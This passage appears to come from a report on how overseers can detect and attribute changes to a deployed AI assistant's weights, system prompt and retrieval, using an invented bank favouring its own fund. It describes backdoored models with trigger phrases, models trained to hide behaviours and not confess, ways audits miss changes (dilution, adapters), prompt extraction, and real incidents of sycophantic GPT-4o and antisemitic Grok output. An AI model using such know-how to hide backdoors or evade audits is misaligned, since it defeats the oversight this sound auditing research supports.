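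In principle, an overseer could repeat the quantization and check whether the file matches. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, tested whether this is possible for 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of GGUF files, a common format for quantized models. None recorded the full software environment that had produced the file, so none met their standard for an exact repeat. The obstacle is often missing information, though. For four repositories, the published details reproduced none of the main 4-bit files. When Liu and Tsai added a compiler setting and, for some models, the precision used for each weight matrix, they reproduced seven of the eight files they tried, bit for bit, on a standard type of processor.

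The company that quantizes the model could sign its own file, but the signature would only show where the file came from. As Liu and Tsai note, someone who puts a backdoor in a quantized model can sign it just as validly. Even quantization, a fairly mechanical step, is hard to repeat exactly, and training involves far more computation and more sources of variation. An overseer should therefore want the saved checkpoint, not just a promise that the bank could train the model again.

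With a LoRA adapter, she can easily check the wrong file. For each weight matrix it changes, the adapter stores two thin matrices, *A* and *B*. The serving software adds (α/*r*)*BA* to the original matrix, where *r* is the adapter's rank (the number of rows in *A*) and α is a scaling setting. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank 8 adapter stores about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The base model's file and its hash stay the same, so the bank could truthfully show matching hashes for March and June while serving an adapter that favours its fund.

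The overseer needs the hash of every file the server loads. If the server chooses among several adapters for each request, she also needs a log of which customer got which adapter. An engineer can also permanently merge an adapter into the base weights rather than loading it separately, which produces a new full-size file with a new hash and leaves no adapter to find.

The labels on adapters aren't very reliable either. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) examined public adapters before combining four of them in an experiment. One belonged to a different base model, and another contained no real change. When the mismatched adapter was included, combining the four appeared to lower the score on a mathematics benchmark by 21.7 percentage points. The drop was 9.2 points after a suitable adapter replaced it.

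Whole models have the same problem. The platform Hugging Face hosted about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, according to *modelDNA* (2026). Uploaders can name the parent model in a metadata field, but the field is optional and nobody verifies it. An earlier survey found that more than 60 per cent of models had no documented parent. Comparing weights can identify some of the missing parents, because a fine-tuned model usually stays numerically close to its parent. *modelDNA* compares samples of weights to find these relationships, and cites at least ten papers in which signs of a model's lineage survived changes such as further training, merging or quantization. In September 2024, users compared weights and found that the claims about Reflection-70B, marketed as a breakthrough fine-tune, didn't hold up. Such comparisons can identify a model's parent, but not the person who trained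 the model.

### Reading the difference between two checkpoints

An auditor with the March and June weights can subtract one set from the other. But full fine-tuning changes almost every weight slightly, and a list of billions of tiny differences is useless to a human reader. Several studies from autumn 2026 try to make the list interpretable.

Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, reduced each difference to one page of text and gave the page to a language model. The updates under review were versions of Gemma 3 270M, a very small model, that Bulut had fine-tuned to write code for web requests. Some contained a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger phrase switches on. When the trigger appeared in a task, the code these versions wrote sent its request to an address ending in "invalid" instead of "test".

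Bulut's script scores every token against parts of the weight change, much as a model scores possible next tokens, and lists the tokens that the change affects most. For one table, it passes 115 tokens from ordinary answers through part of the last layer, once with the old weights and once with the new, and records which tokens the new weights score higher. On the page for one backdoored update, a row showed that the update raised the score of "invalid" wherever the model was about to write "test". None of 22 clean updates did the same. Most of the other rows were noise, such as punctuation.

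The reviewing model, GPT-6 Astra, also read a short brief that explained what the update was supposed to change. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored updates and described the change correctly in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean updates, or 2.2 per cent. Even at this low false-alarm rate, most alarms could be false, because backdoors are presumably rare. If one update in 100 had a backdoor, a reviewer with these rates would flag about 85 backdoored and 217 clean updates out of 10,000, so roughly seven in ten alarms would be false.

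The model flagged none of the 47 when Bulut removed the rows that showed the redirect, and one when the brief allowed the redirect. The weights may show that a model redirects requests, but they can't show whether the customer asked for that, so the method needs a record of the customer's instructions as well as a trace in the weights.

The results were much worse outside the case Bulut had designed the page for. The reviewer missed all 12 backdoors that changed a single character of an address and all 8 that disabled an error check. It also flagged none of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters. These adapters changed only the attention parts of the model, so the page's most informative table, which covers a different part, was empty. Other ways of reading an adapter might do better. Bulut didn't test the method against an attacker who knew it, and the only check on a larger model was a small trial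 on one with a billion weights.

In the same study, running the model worked better than reading its weights. Bulut gave the base model and the update six ordinary tasks, without the trigger, and listed the tokens that the update made more likely. With this list, the reviewer flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored updates and 41 of the 48 adapters. The backdoor slightly affected ordinary answers, making "invalid" more likely even though the model still wrote "test". An auditor who can safely run both checkpoints should probably start with this comparison.

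Bulut's page can't reveal the trigger, but *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that often can. Without running the suspect model, an auditor scores every token against the difference between its weights and those of a trusted model, then compares the scores with those from clean fine-tunes. In many cases, the top-ranked token out of at least 49,152 was part of the trigger phrase.

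An overseer who inspects a model's weights can detect a change but misidentify its effect, and then look for the wrong behaviour. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), Astra read the raw weights of small language models without running any code. It flagged a model poisoned during its original training in all ten runs, and one poisoned by later fine-tuning in seven. It mostly concluded that the second model had been trained to stop writing early, but the attack actually made the model produce gibberish after a trigger word.

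### Measuring how much harmful training a checkpoint has had

In *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to detect harmful SFT and measure how much of it there was. SFT, or supervised fine-tuning, means training on example answers. Their method, TRACE, starts with a trusted base model, from which they train three sets of reference checkpoints. One set learns to comply with harmful requests, another to refuse them, and the third to do ordinary tasks such as mathematics.

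The method averages the weight changes for each set. *C* is the average harmful change, and *N* is the midpoint of the other two averages. Given an unknown checkpoint, the method finds the non-negative numbers *a* and *b* that bring *aC* + *bN* as close as possible to the checkpoint's own change. The score is *a* / (*a* + *b*), so if *a* is 0.3 and *b* is 0.9, the score is 0.25. A higher score should go with a larger share of harmful training data, but a score of 0.25 doesn't mean that a quarter of the data was harmful.

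Across 760 checkpoints trained on mixtures of 0 to 100 per cent harmful examples, the score rose very consistently with the harmful share. In each of four model families, the rank correlation between the two was at least 0.986, where 1 means the rankings match exactly. The researchers also trained pairs of checkpoints on the same harmful questions, one with compliant answers and the other with refusals. The compliant checkpoints scored higher, which suggests that the score reflects what the model learned to do and not just the subjects in its data. TRACE separated checkpoints trained on 5 per cent harmful examples from harmless ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.995.

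The method initially failed on backdoors, with an AUC of 0.232. Guessing would give 0.5, so the score tended to rank backdoored models as less harmful than clean ones. After the researchers added backdoored models to the reference sets, the AUC rose to 0.721. An auditor therefore needs reference models for the kind of change she suspects. At the bank, she could fine-tune copies of the March model to favour one fund, fine-tune other copies on neutral financial advice, and see which group the June weights resemble. In Bao and colleagues' tests, four to eight reference runs of each kind worked nearly as well as sixteen, so the number of runs might be manageable. But they tested only supervised fine-tuning, on models of up to 32 billion weights, and nobody has tried the method on a commercial preference.

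### Differences in activations on ordinary text

An auditor can also run both checkpoints on the same text and compare their activations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) did this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, using random web pages unrelated to the training. For each of 10,000 texts, they recorded both models' middle-layer activations on the first five tokens, then averaged the differences at each position. They interpreted the resulting vectors by converting them into the tokens they most resemble and by using them to steer the fine-tuned model, which exaggerates whatever the training taught it.

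One of their test models had learned to give risky financial advice. The vectors produced tokens such as "stocks", "options" and "investments". When the researchers added a vector and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about tripling risk and high-growth stocks. From these clues, a language model acting as the auditor correctly concluded that the training had promoted risky, high-return strategies.

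Across 33 such models, the auditor with the activation clues identified at least the broad aim of the training in 91 per cent of cases. An auditor that could only chat with the models did so in 39 per cent, even with ten times as many questions. The clues still appeared when the comparison used a much earlier version of the model, from before its general chat training. If the bank has deleted its March checkpoint, the overseer might therefore learn something by comparing the June weights with the version the model's maker published.

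Minder and colleagues stress that these models were unusually easy to audit. Every training example concerned the same subject, so the model could improve its predictions by favouring that subject all the time. Broad chat training left little or no readable trace. When the training data was mixed with an equal amount of unrelated text, the auditor failed in every setting tested. In some cases the mixing also weakened what the model was meant to learn, so hiding a change this way may make it less effective. The bank might dilute the trace unintentionally, because a sensible engineer would train the assistant on many kinds of customer question, with investment advice as one topic among dozens.

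Messenger's activation test checks for altered safety training and can start from a single model. The tester runs 16 pairs of similar prompts, one harmful and one harmless, such as requests for instructions to build an explosive device and to build a birdhouse. She then measures how far apart the activations for the harmful and harmless prompts are, in standard deviations. A score above 3.5 is a pass, and one below 2 suggests that the model has no safety training.

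Messenger tried the test on 14 models, setting the thresholds for each one from the other 13, and classified 10 correctly. Models without safety training were easy to spot, with scores of 0.48 and 0.69 for two base versions of Llama. But DarkIdol, a version of Llama fine-tuned to stop refusing, scored 5.45 even though it complied with nearly every harmful request. An ordinary release of a Mistral model scored only 1.39. Flagging it was useful because it complied with most harmful requests, but nobody had tampered with it.

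A further check compares the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts with the same direction in a clean original. Messenger reports that this check caught an altered Gemma model that had passed the first test, but the published figures don't quite support that. The similarity averaged 0.83 across layers, when the stated limit for failure is below 0.8, and the separation had drifted by about 15 per cent, when the limit is above 20 per cent. The similarity fell to 0.70 in some layers, so an auditor who looked at every layer might have noticed the change. The check also missed DarkIdol.

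### Audits that search for hidden behaviour

Often the auditor doesn't know what to look for. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of a Llama model with 70 billion weights to measure how well audits work in that situation. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, promoting itself or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers then trained the models not to confess. An AI agent questioned each model, using different sets of tools in different trials, then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

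The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of audits with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0 per cent with the best tool. That tool used another model to write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or changed the activations did worse, and several did no better than chat, but they sometimes helped a great deal on particular behaviours. For one group of models that opposed AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 audits with chat and in 8 with a tool that breaks activations down into recognisable concepts.

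The training method mattered about as much as the tools. The average success rate was 51.3 per cent when the researchers taught a behaviour through documents describing it and used the weaker form of training against confession. It was 22.2 per cent when they used example conversations and the stronger form. The bank's adviser transcripts are closer to the example conversations, although the bank would have little reason to train its assistant against confessing.

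Results for the same kind of tool can also conflict. In AuditBench, steering models towards honesty lowered the agent's success rate to 22.3 per cent, because the models often admitted to faults they didn't have. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, report that their version of honesty steering doubled the discovery rate on the same benchmark. They calculate the steering direction differently and apply it only to tokens that look dishonest, which may explain the gap. Either way, a clean audit is weak evidence that a model has no hidden faults.

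AuditBench's tools, as Sheshadri and colleagues describe them, examine the altered model on its own. An overseer with the bank's March weights could also put every question to both versions. She also has a specific suspicion, and checking whether a model favours one fund is much easier than guessing which behaviour someone has trained into it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI once had nearly everything an investigator of a weight change could want, but still couldn't say with confidence what had gone wrong. It began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday the company edited the system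 prompt to reduce the effect. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI had kept the old checkpoint, so it could reverse the change without knowing the cause. Over those days, users got the new weights with the original prompt, then the new weights with an edited prompt, and then the old weights. During each rollout, different users had different versions. An outside tester who compared answers from Saturday and early Monday could have mistaken the effect of the prompt edit for a change in the model.

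OpenAI's explanation of the cause changed within days. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Its longer account of 2 May described several changes to the training, involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, among other things. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. During this stage of training, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an "early assessment" and said only that each change "may have played a part".

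A firmer answer would require training models with different combinations of the changes. Three changes would give eight combinations, and OpenAI listed more than three. Neither account mentions such an experiment. The old and new weights alone wouldn't settle the matter, because all the changes went into a single updated model.

OpenAI's internal records were more informative about the decision to release the update. Its standard evaluations and a trial with a small group of users had gone well, but some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway, and later called this the wrong decision. Outsiders know about the testers' concerns only because OpenAI chose to disclose them. The company also admitted that it hadn't announced the update in advance and had included too little about the changes in its release notes.

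### What each kind of access would settle at the bank

| The overseer has | Detect | Attribute | Reconstruct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An account on the bank's website | A shift in the answers, if she has a sample from March | Neither the weights nor a person | Nothing |
| The June weights and the maker's published model | Any difference between the two | Perhaps the subject of narrow training, but not its date | The June weights |
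| The March and June weights, with all adapters | Any change to the files between the two dates | Whether the new weights favour the fund, but not who wanted that | The weights for both dates |
| The same files, plus training and deployment records | When the new weights went live | The data, the people who approved the run and perhaps their reasons | Which customers got which weights, if the logs go that far |

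Every row below the first assumes that the bank has handed over the files its servers actually used. Suppose it has, and that with everything else held constant, the model recommends the bank's fund in 20 of the 100 answers with the March weights and in 44 with the June weights. Fine-tuning then accounts for nearly all of the rise that the consumer group found. The weights would look the same whether someone wanted this result or the model picked up the advisers' habits, but the transcripts and approval tickets might show which happened.

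If the files from the two dates match, and the servers loaded no adapter in either month, she can rule out fine-tuning without interpreting the weights.

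## System prompts: readable text that can be changed in minutes

If the bank's weights match, the overseer can turn to the system prompt. She needs no special tools to understand an instruction such as "where several products suit the customer, mention our own fund first". If she has the prompts from March and June, she can find the new line in seconds. But an employee can add that line just as quickly, and the overseer can see the March wording only if the bank kept it.

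### What a version history records

Many developers keep prompts alongside their code in Git, a program that tracks changes to files. Each saved change, called a commit, includes the new text, the author's name, the time and a short message. A company can also require a colleague to approve each change, and record the approval. From this history, the overseer can see exactly how the March and June prompts differ. She can also see the name recorded with each edit, which she could not get by comparing weights.

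She may still not find the reason. *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,262 prompt changes from 243 open-source projects on GitHub. Developers had documented only 21.9 per cent of the changes in their commit messages, and some of those messages were as brief as "Tweak prompts". A bank's change controls may well be stricter than those of open-source projects.

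The names and dates in Git aren't proof by themselves either. The software developer Simon Willison keeps a Git history of the prompts that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, and he backdated the commits to match the dates of the original prompts, as he explains in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026). He does this openly, to make the prompts easier to compare, but someone at the bank could use the same feature to make a June edit look like a February one. A copy of the history held outside the bank would expose the false date.

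Some companies keep the prompt in a database field instead, so that staff can edit it from a web page. If saving a new version overwrites the old one, the overseer gets only the current prompt and perhaps the name of the last person to edit it. Earlier wording survives only in backups, request logs or customers' screenshots. An employee could add the line about the fund in April and delete it the day the regulator calls, and the prompt would look the same as it did in March.

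### The template and the text the model receives

The stored prompt is usually a template with gaps that the software fills in for each request. One template that Tafreshipour and colleagues reproduce has gaps for column names, the user's query and a list of search results. They also found that developers often split a prompt across several variables and join the pieces just before sending them to the model.

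Suppose the bank's template reads:

```
You are the bank's savings assistant. Today is {date}.
Be polite and mention that investments can lose value.
{campaign_note}
```

The marketing department controls the campaign note, which was blank in March. In June the bank runs an experiment in which half of all customers get the note "Mention our own fund first" and the other half still get a blank one. The template's version history shows no edits since March, so an overseer who reads only the template would wrongly conclude that nobody had changed the prompt.

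To reconstruct an answer, she needs the rendered prompt, which is the text after the software has filled in every blank in the template. The bank could log that text for each request. Alternatively, it could log the template version and every value inserted into it, including the customer's experiment group, as long as it keeps the code that combines them.

Part of the rendered prompt may come from another company. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) describes a "prompt stack" to which the model's developer, the company deploying it and the user each add instructions without seeing all of one another's. *Position is Power* (2025) also notes that users rarely see these layers or the conflicts between them.

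Willison's *54 posts tagged "system-prompts"* includes an example from August 2025. He asked GPT-5 for the current date through OpenAI's API without a system prompt, and it answered correctly. When he added a system prompt telling it to speak French, it gave the date in French. OpenAI was apparently adding its own text to the input. A bank that rented such a model could keep complete records of its own prompt and still lack part of the model's input.

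### The Grok incidents of February, May and July 2025

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs the chatbot Grok, which also replies to posts on the social network X. Three times in 2025 the company blamed the system prompt for behaviour that had caused a scandal. The evidence available to outsiders was different each time.

In February, X users found an instruction in Grok's prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". They could read the prompt because xAI didn't stop the bot from showing it. The instruction didn't reliably work. Euronews (2025) describes an archived conversation in which Grok revealed the instruction but still named Musk as "a notable contender" for the biggest spreader of disinformation on X.

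xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the change. According to Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, he blamed an employee who had made it without asking anyone. He said that xAI reverted it as soon as people pointed it out and that Musk was not involved. Euronews put questions to Grok afterwards and got answers consistent with the removal. In the posts that Nolan quotes, Babuschkin didn't name the employee or say when the edit went live, so outsiders couldn't check who was responsible or how long the instruction had been running.

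On 14 May, Grok began adding claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa to its replies to unrelated questions. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists some of these questions, including one about how often HBO had renamed its streaming service. CNBC reproduced the behaviour. The behaviour lasted several hours, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*.

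The next day xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt of the reply bot on X at about 3:15 AM PST. California was on daylight time in May, so the stated time could be off by an hour. According to the full statement, which VentureBeat reproduces, the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and whoever made it had circumvented the code review for prompts. xAI promised tighter checks, a monitoring team working around the clock, and publication of its prompts on GitHub. It didn't name the person, explain how they had got around the review, or release the altered text. Kröger and Barkett (2025) couldn't include that prompt in their experiments for *Don't Change My View* because xAI never made it public. The behaviour fits a prompt edit, but outsiders have only xAI's word that this was the cause.

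In July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI traced this to an update at about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the company said the update changed an "upstream code path" and unexpectedly brought back a set of old instructions. The update ran for 16 hours, until xAI temporarily disabled the bot at about 3 PM the next day. xAI says it had noticed the problem that morning. If its account is right, the change was in the code that assembles the prompt, and a template file's history might not have shown it.

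xAI's account of the cause, which Willison (2025) quotes, was much more specific than in May. The company ran ablations, which means removing parts of the prompt and checking whether the behaviour goes away. It blamed three instructions. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another asked it to match the tone of the post it was answering, and a third began "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging". A reviewer could easily have approved the last two. Neumann and colleagues, who reviewed 287 papers on system-level instructions, found contradictory claims about what such instructions achieve, and warn that controlling the text doesn't guarantee control of the behaviour.

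xAI blamed the prompt and not the underlying model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, doubted that a prompt edit could be the whole explanation, because he thought a similar edit wouldn't push other companies' models that far. The two accounts are compatible. xAI's ablations could show which lines set the behaviour off in that particular model, but they kept the weights fixed, so they couldn't show how much the training had contributed. For that, xAI would have had to run the same prompt on different weights.

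### Published prompts and the prompts in use

After the May incident, xAI began publishing its prompts on GitHub, where outsiders could follow some of its later fixes. In July, for example, Grok searched the web for its own surname and found the "MechaHitler" meme. xAI added an instruction not to trust outside sources about Grok's identity. Willison could quote the new wording from the commit and see that xAI later added three words.

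The same month showed the limits of this. On 10 July, Willison guessed that the antisemitic posts came from lines in the published prompt, including one telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Two days later xAI blamed different lines. *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* points out that one of these, about offending people, doesn't appear anywhere in the published history. The old instructions may have predated the repository, or xAI may have kept them in a file it didn't publish. If xAI's explanation is right, an expert who read the published prompt carefully still picked out the wrong text. Willison criticised the company's manual publishing process and suggested updating the repository automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. That would prevent accidental omissions, but readers would still have to trust xAI to connect the repository to the right system.

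The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) compared eight AI developers in November 2025 and found that only xAI and Anthropic published the prompts of their main systems. xAI then seems to have stopped updating its repository. At the end of May 2026, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page on a site that tracks GitHub projects, listed the last commit as six months old. In July 2026 xAI released the code of its coding agent, Grok Build, including the main prompt template. But Willison notes in *13 posts tagged "xai"* that it did so in a single commit, so readers can't see how the prompt developed.

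Anthropic's archive is more current. It covers models back to Claude 3 in 2024, and Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives a version dated 9 November 2026. Willison compared the prompts for two models and found that the one for Claude Fable 5.1 had a long new section against reproducing song lyrics. Anthropic had added it within days of news that two music publishers were suing the company. He doubted that this was a coincidence, but the published text has no author, reviewer or reason attached, so the motive remains a guess.

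The archive covers only the Claude website and mobile apps. Developers who use the API, Claude Code or the office assistant Claude Cowork get different prompts or none. Even for the website, the published text is a template with a placeholder for the date, and it omits some of what the model receives. Willison noticed that the Fable 5.1 prompt no longer mentioned a tool for ending abusive conversations, yet the model could describe detailed rules for using it. When asked where the rules came from, the model answered that the software adds a separate block of text for each feature that is switched on.

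According to its prompt for Opus 5, Anthropic may also append reminders to a user's message when the message triggers an automatic filter. The prompt also says that the company redirects some requests from Claude Fable 5 to Opus 5, on average in less than 5 per cent of sessions. An overseer investigating a redirected answer would read the wrong prompt if she looked up the one for the model the customer had selected.

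A company can also change the input for particular requests without telling anyone at the time. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model's system card, a technical document published with it, described a limit on requests about building highly capable AI. According to *Behold Mythos!*, the company planned to make the model less effective at these requests through methods such as "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning", without notifying the user. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic backed down after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". While the limit was in force, a user who got a poor answer couldn't have told from the published prompt whether the limit had been applied or which method was used.

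### Prompt Detective

An overseer who has the wording of a prompt can test whether a service appears to be using it. Levin and colleagues designed a method for this in 2025, called Prompt Detective, to help companies find out whether someone had copied their prompts. Kröger and Barkett set out the steps:

1. The tester chooses a set of questions. She puts each one several times to the live service, and the same number of times to a reference model running the candidate prompt.
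2. A separate program, called an embedding model, turns each answer into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Answers with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. She averages the lists for the service and the lists for the reference model, which gives two mean embeddings, μ₁ and μ₂.
4. She calculates their cosine similarity, μ₁·μ₂ / (|μ₁||μ₂|), which is 1 if the two averages point in exactly the same direction and lower if they diverge.
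5. She runs a permutation test, like the one for logprobs, but shuffles the answers separately for each question. After each shuffle, she recalculates the similarity.

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose μ₁ is (0.90, 0.40) and μ₂ is (0.70, 0.70). The top of the fraction is 0.90 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.91, and the lengths of the two lists are about 0.985 and 0.990, so the similarity is about 0.93. If only 30 of 10,000 shuffles give a similarity that low or lower, the p-value is 0.003, and the tester concludes that the prompts differ. The tester shuffles answers within each question because answers about pensions differ from answers about mortgages, whichever prompt is in use.

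Kröger and Barkett adapted the method to look for ideological bias. They compared a service's answers with its own earlier answers rather than with answers given under a known prompt, so the tester doesn't need to know the prompt's wording. They then simulated an operator who changes the prompt between the two samples, and left it unchanged in some trials as a control.

| Change to the prompt | Models | Changes detected | False alarms |
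| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A religious identity | GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 | 222 of 231 | 3 of 69 |
| Belief in a conspiracy theory, with instructions not to mention it | GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 | 185 of 186 | 2 of 114 |
| A conservative Christian worldview, added to xAI's published prompt | Grok 4 | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 |

The conspiracy result is the most relevant to an overseer because the questions were about general politics, never the theory. All 37 detections in the Grok 4 result concern one modified prompt, so that result is less impressive than it looks. Most of the prompts in the other trials were short, and the added line made up much of the text. A single sentence about funds in a prompt of several thousand words might be harder to detect.

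In this adapted form, the method is another general change test, and Kröger and Barkett assume that the model stays the same. The method also reacts to trivial edits. Kröger and Barkett report that Levin and colleagues could detect even typing errors in a system prompt.

The original form has a narrower use that an overseer will often need, which is checking whether the prompt the bank has handed over is the one its customers are getting. She needs both the candidate prompt and the model. If the answers differ, something is missing or wrong, though it could be as harmless as a date she filled in differently. If they don't, she has only "insufficient evidence" of a difference. She would probably miss an extra instruction about investments if she asked only about lost bank cards.

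### Asking the model for its own prompt

A tester without a candidate can ask the model to print its instructions, as the X users did with Grok in February. The model can often copy them correctly because they are part of its input. But it generates the copy like any other answer, so it may leave lines out or invent plausible ones. Neumann and colleagues note that many models also have instructions to refuse such requests.

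Grok's answers during the May incident show that such an account may be weak evidence. When CNBC asked whether it was programmed to promote the "white genocide" claims, the bot denied it. Later it told a user that "some rogue employee" had changed its prompt. That reply also mentioned being watched around the clock, which resembles the monitoring team described in xAI's statement. The bot was probably repeating the company's explanation, so its reply doesn't count as independent support for it.

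Even a long, detailed copy of a system prompt may come from somewhere other than the model's own instructions. In July 2025 a user got Grok 4 Heavy, the most expensive version, to print part of what looked like its prompt. Willison pointed out that the model might have found the ordinary Grok 4's prompt on the web. He couldn't tell which had happened, because xAI doesn't show how Heavy produces its answers.

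Asking for the instructions repeatedly helps to check them, because a model is unlikely to invent identical wording again and again. When OpenAI introduced a study mode for ChatGPT, Willison asked for its instructions in several different ways, got the same text each time, and concluded that it was probably genuine. But the text could still be incomplete, and it doesn't show who wrote it. In February, Babuschkin's confirmation settled the matter.

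### What each overseer could learn about the bank's prompt

The consumer group can ask the bank's assistant for its instructions. If several customers independently get the line about mentioning the bank's fund first, the group has a good lead and a reason to demand the bank's records. If the assistant refuses or prints something harmless, the group learns very little. It can recover the March prompt only if someone asked for it in March and saved the reply.

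An auditor with only the model files is no better placed, since the files don't contain the prompt. (If an operator converts a prompt into a change to the weights, the files will contain that change.) If the bank also supplies the March and June prompts, she can run the same weights on the savings questions with each prompt. If the assistant recommends the bank's fund in 21 answers with the March prompt and 44 with the June prompt, the new wording accounts for nearly all of the rise from 20 to 45. Running this test gives her a much clearer result than reading the two prompts and guessing their effect.

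*AISPA* (2026) proposes giving auditors such access before a product launches. Developers would submit their prompts confidentially to independent reviewers, who would check them for manipulation, conflicts of interest and other problems. A reviewer would probably object to an instruction to put the bank's fund first. But the bank could add it the day after the review, or put it in the campaign note instead of the template. The proposal would need a rule for later edits and some way to check that the bank follows it.

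An investigator with the bank's records might find that a product manager wrote the line on 12 May, a colleague approved it an hour later, and the ticket gives a sales target as the reason. The investigator could then say how the model's behaviour was changed, who wrote and approved the change, and why, which the other overseers can't do. To explain the answer one customer got on 3 June, the investigator also needs the rendered prompt for her conversation. If the bank saved only the template and her experiment group is missing from the log, the investigator can't tell whether her prompt included the line about the fund.

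## Retrieval: evidence spread over documents, indexes and the live web

Even if the bank's weights and system prompt are unchanged, the flattering brochure in the document index may have changed the model's behaviour. An overseer can read the brochure as easily as the system prompt, but it is harder to find out which passages the software fetched for a particular customer, and why.

### How a brochure reaches the model

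The software splits each document into passages. An embedding model, like the one in Prompt Detective, turns each passage into a vector, and the software stores the vectors in an index. When a customer asks a question, the software embeds it too and scores each passage by its similarity to the question, often using cosine similarity. It then puts the few highest-scoring passages into the model's input. This is usually called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

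Even the point at which a document is split can affect an answer. If the split falls between the brochure's table of returns and its note about charges, the model may get the returns without the charges.

In this invented example, the software passes on the top two passages. In April an engineer adds 0.05 to the score of every passage about the bank's own products:

| Passage | Score in March | Score in June |
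| --- | --- | --- |
| Index tracker factsheet | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Bond fund factsheet | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Brochure for the bank's fund | 0.74 | 0.79 |

The brochure moves from third place to second and pushes out the bond fund. All three documents have the same hashes as before, so an overseer who compared only the documents would find no change. A new embedding model could have the same effect because it would rescore every passage, and a filter that drops a rival's factsheet could too.

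| Change | Record that would reveal it |
| --- | --- |
| Someone adds or edits a document | A history of the index, with each document's hash, the time and the user's account |
| An engineer changes the ranking rule | The version history of the search code and its settings, and the scores for each request |
| The bank switches to a new embedding model | The model's name and version, and the date the bank rebuilt the index |
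| Someone blocks or favours a source | The filter's settings, and the list of passages before and after filtering |
| The software stores a memory about a customer | A log of each memory's creation, edits, deletion and use |

Memories are easy to overlook because they can affect a single customer. Suppose a customer says in April that she trusts the bank's own products, and the software saves this and adds it to her later conversations. The consumer group would never see the effect because it asks from a fresh account. *MemTrace* (2026) describes a tool that keeps the kind of log listed in the table's last row. Without such a log, an investigator may blame the wrong part of the system. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) cites a study in which the effects of a poisoned shared memory looked like those of a misaligned model, and warns that operators may retrain a model when they should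 quarantine its memory.

Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, studied the traces left by an assistant's memory. They installed OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, on a virtual machine and compared copies of the disk from before and after each action. OpenClaw keeps its memories in plain text files. Its transcripts include the edits it makes to them, so an investigator can often work out what a file used to contain. But the transcripts don't record changes the owner makes in a text editor. OpenClaw also doesn't save the full input it sends to the model, and its clean-up routine deletes runtime logs more than 24 hours old.

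### What citations leave out

Some assistants list sources with their answers, and most customers will get no other evidence of retrieval. The list's value as evidence depends partly on how the software produces it. According to *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026), the model may add citations as it writes, or the software may select passages beforehand and have the model write only from those. In other systems, a separate program looks for supporting sources after the model has finished, so the pages it finds may have played no part in the answer.

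A citation can also be accurate but misleading. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) points out that a model may write an answer it learned in training and then attach a passage that happens to fit. If the bank had fine-tuned its model to favour the fund, the assistant could recommend the fund because of that training but cite the brochure, and deleting the brochure would change very little.

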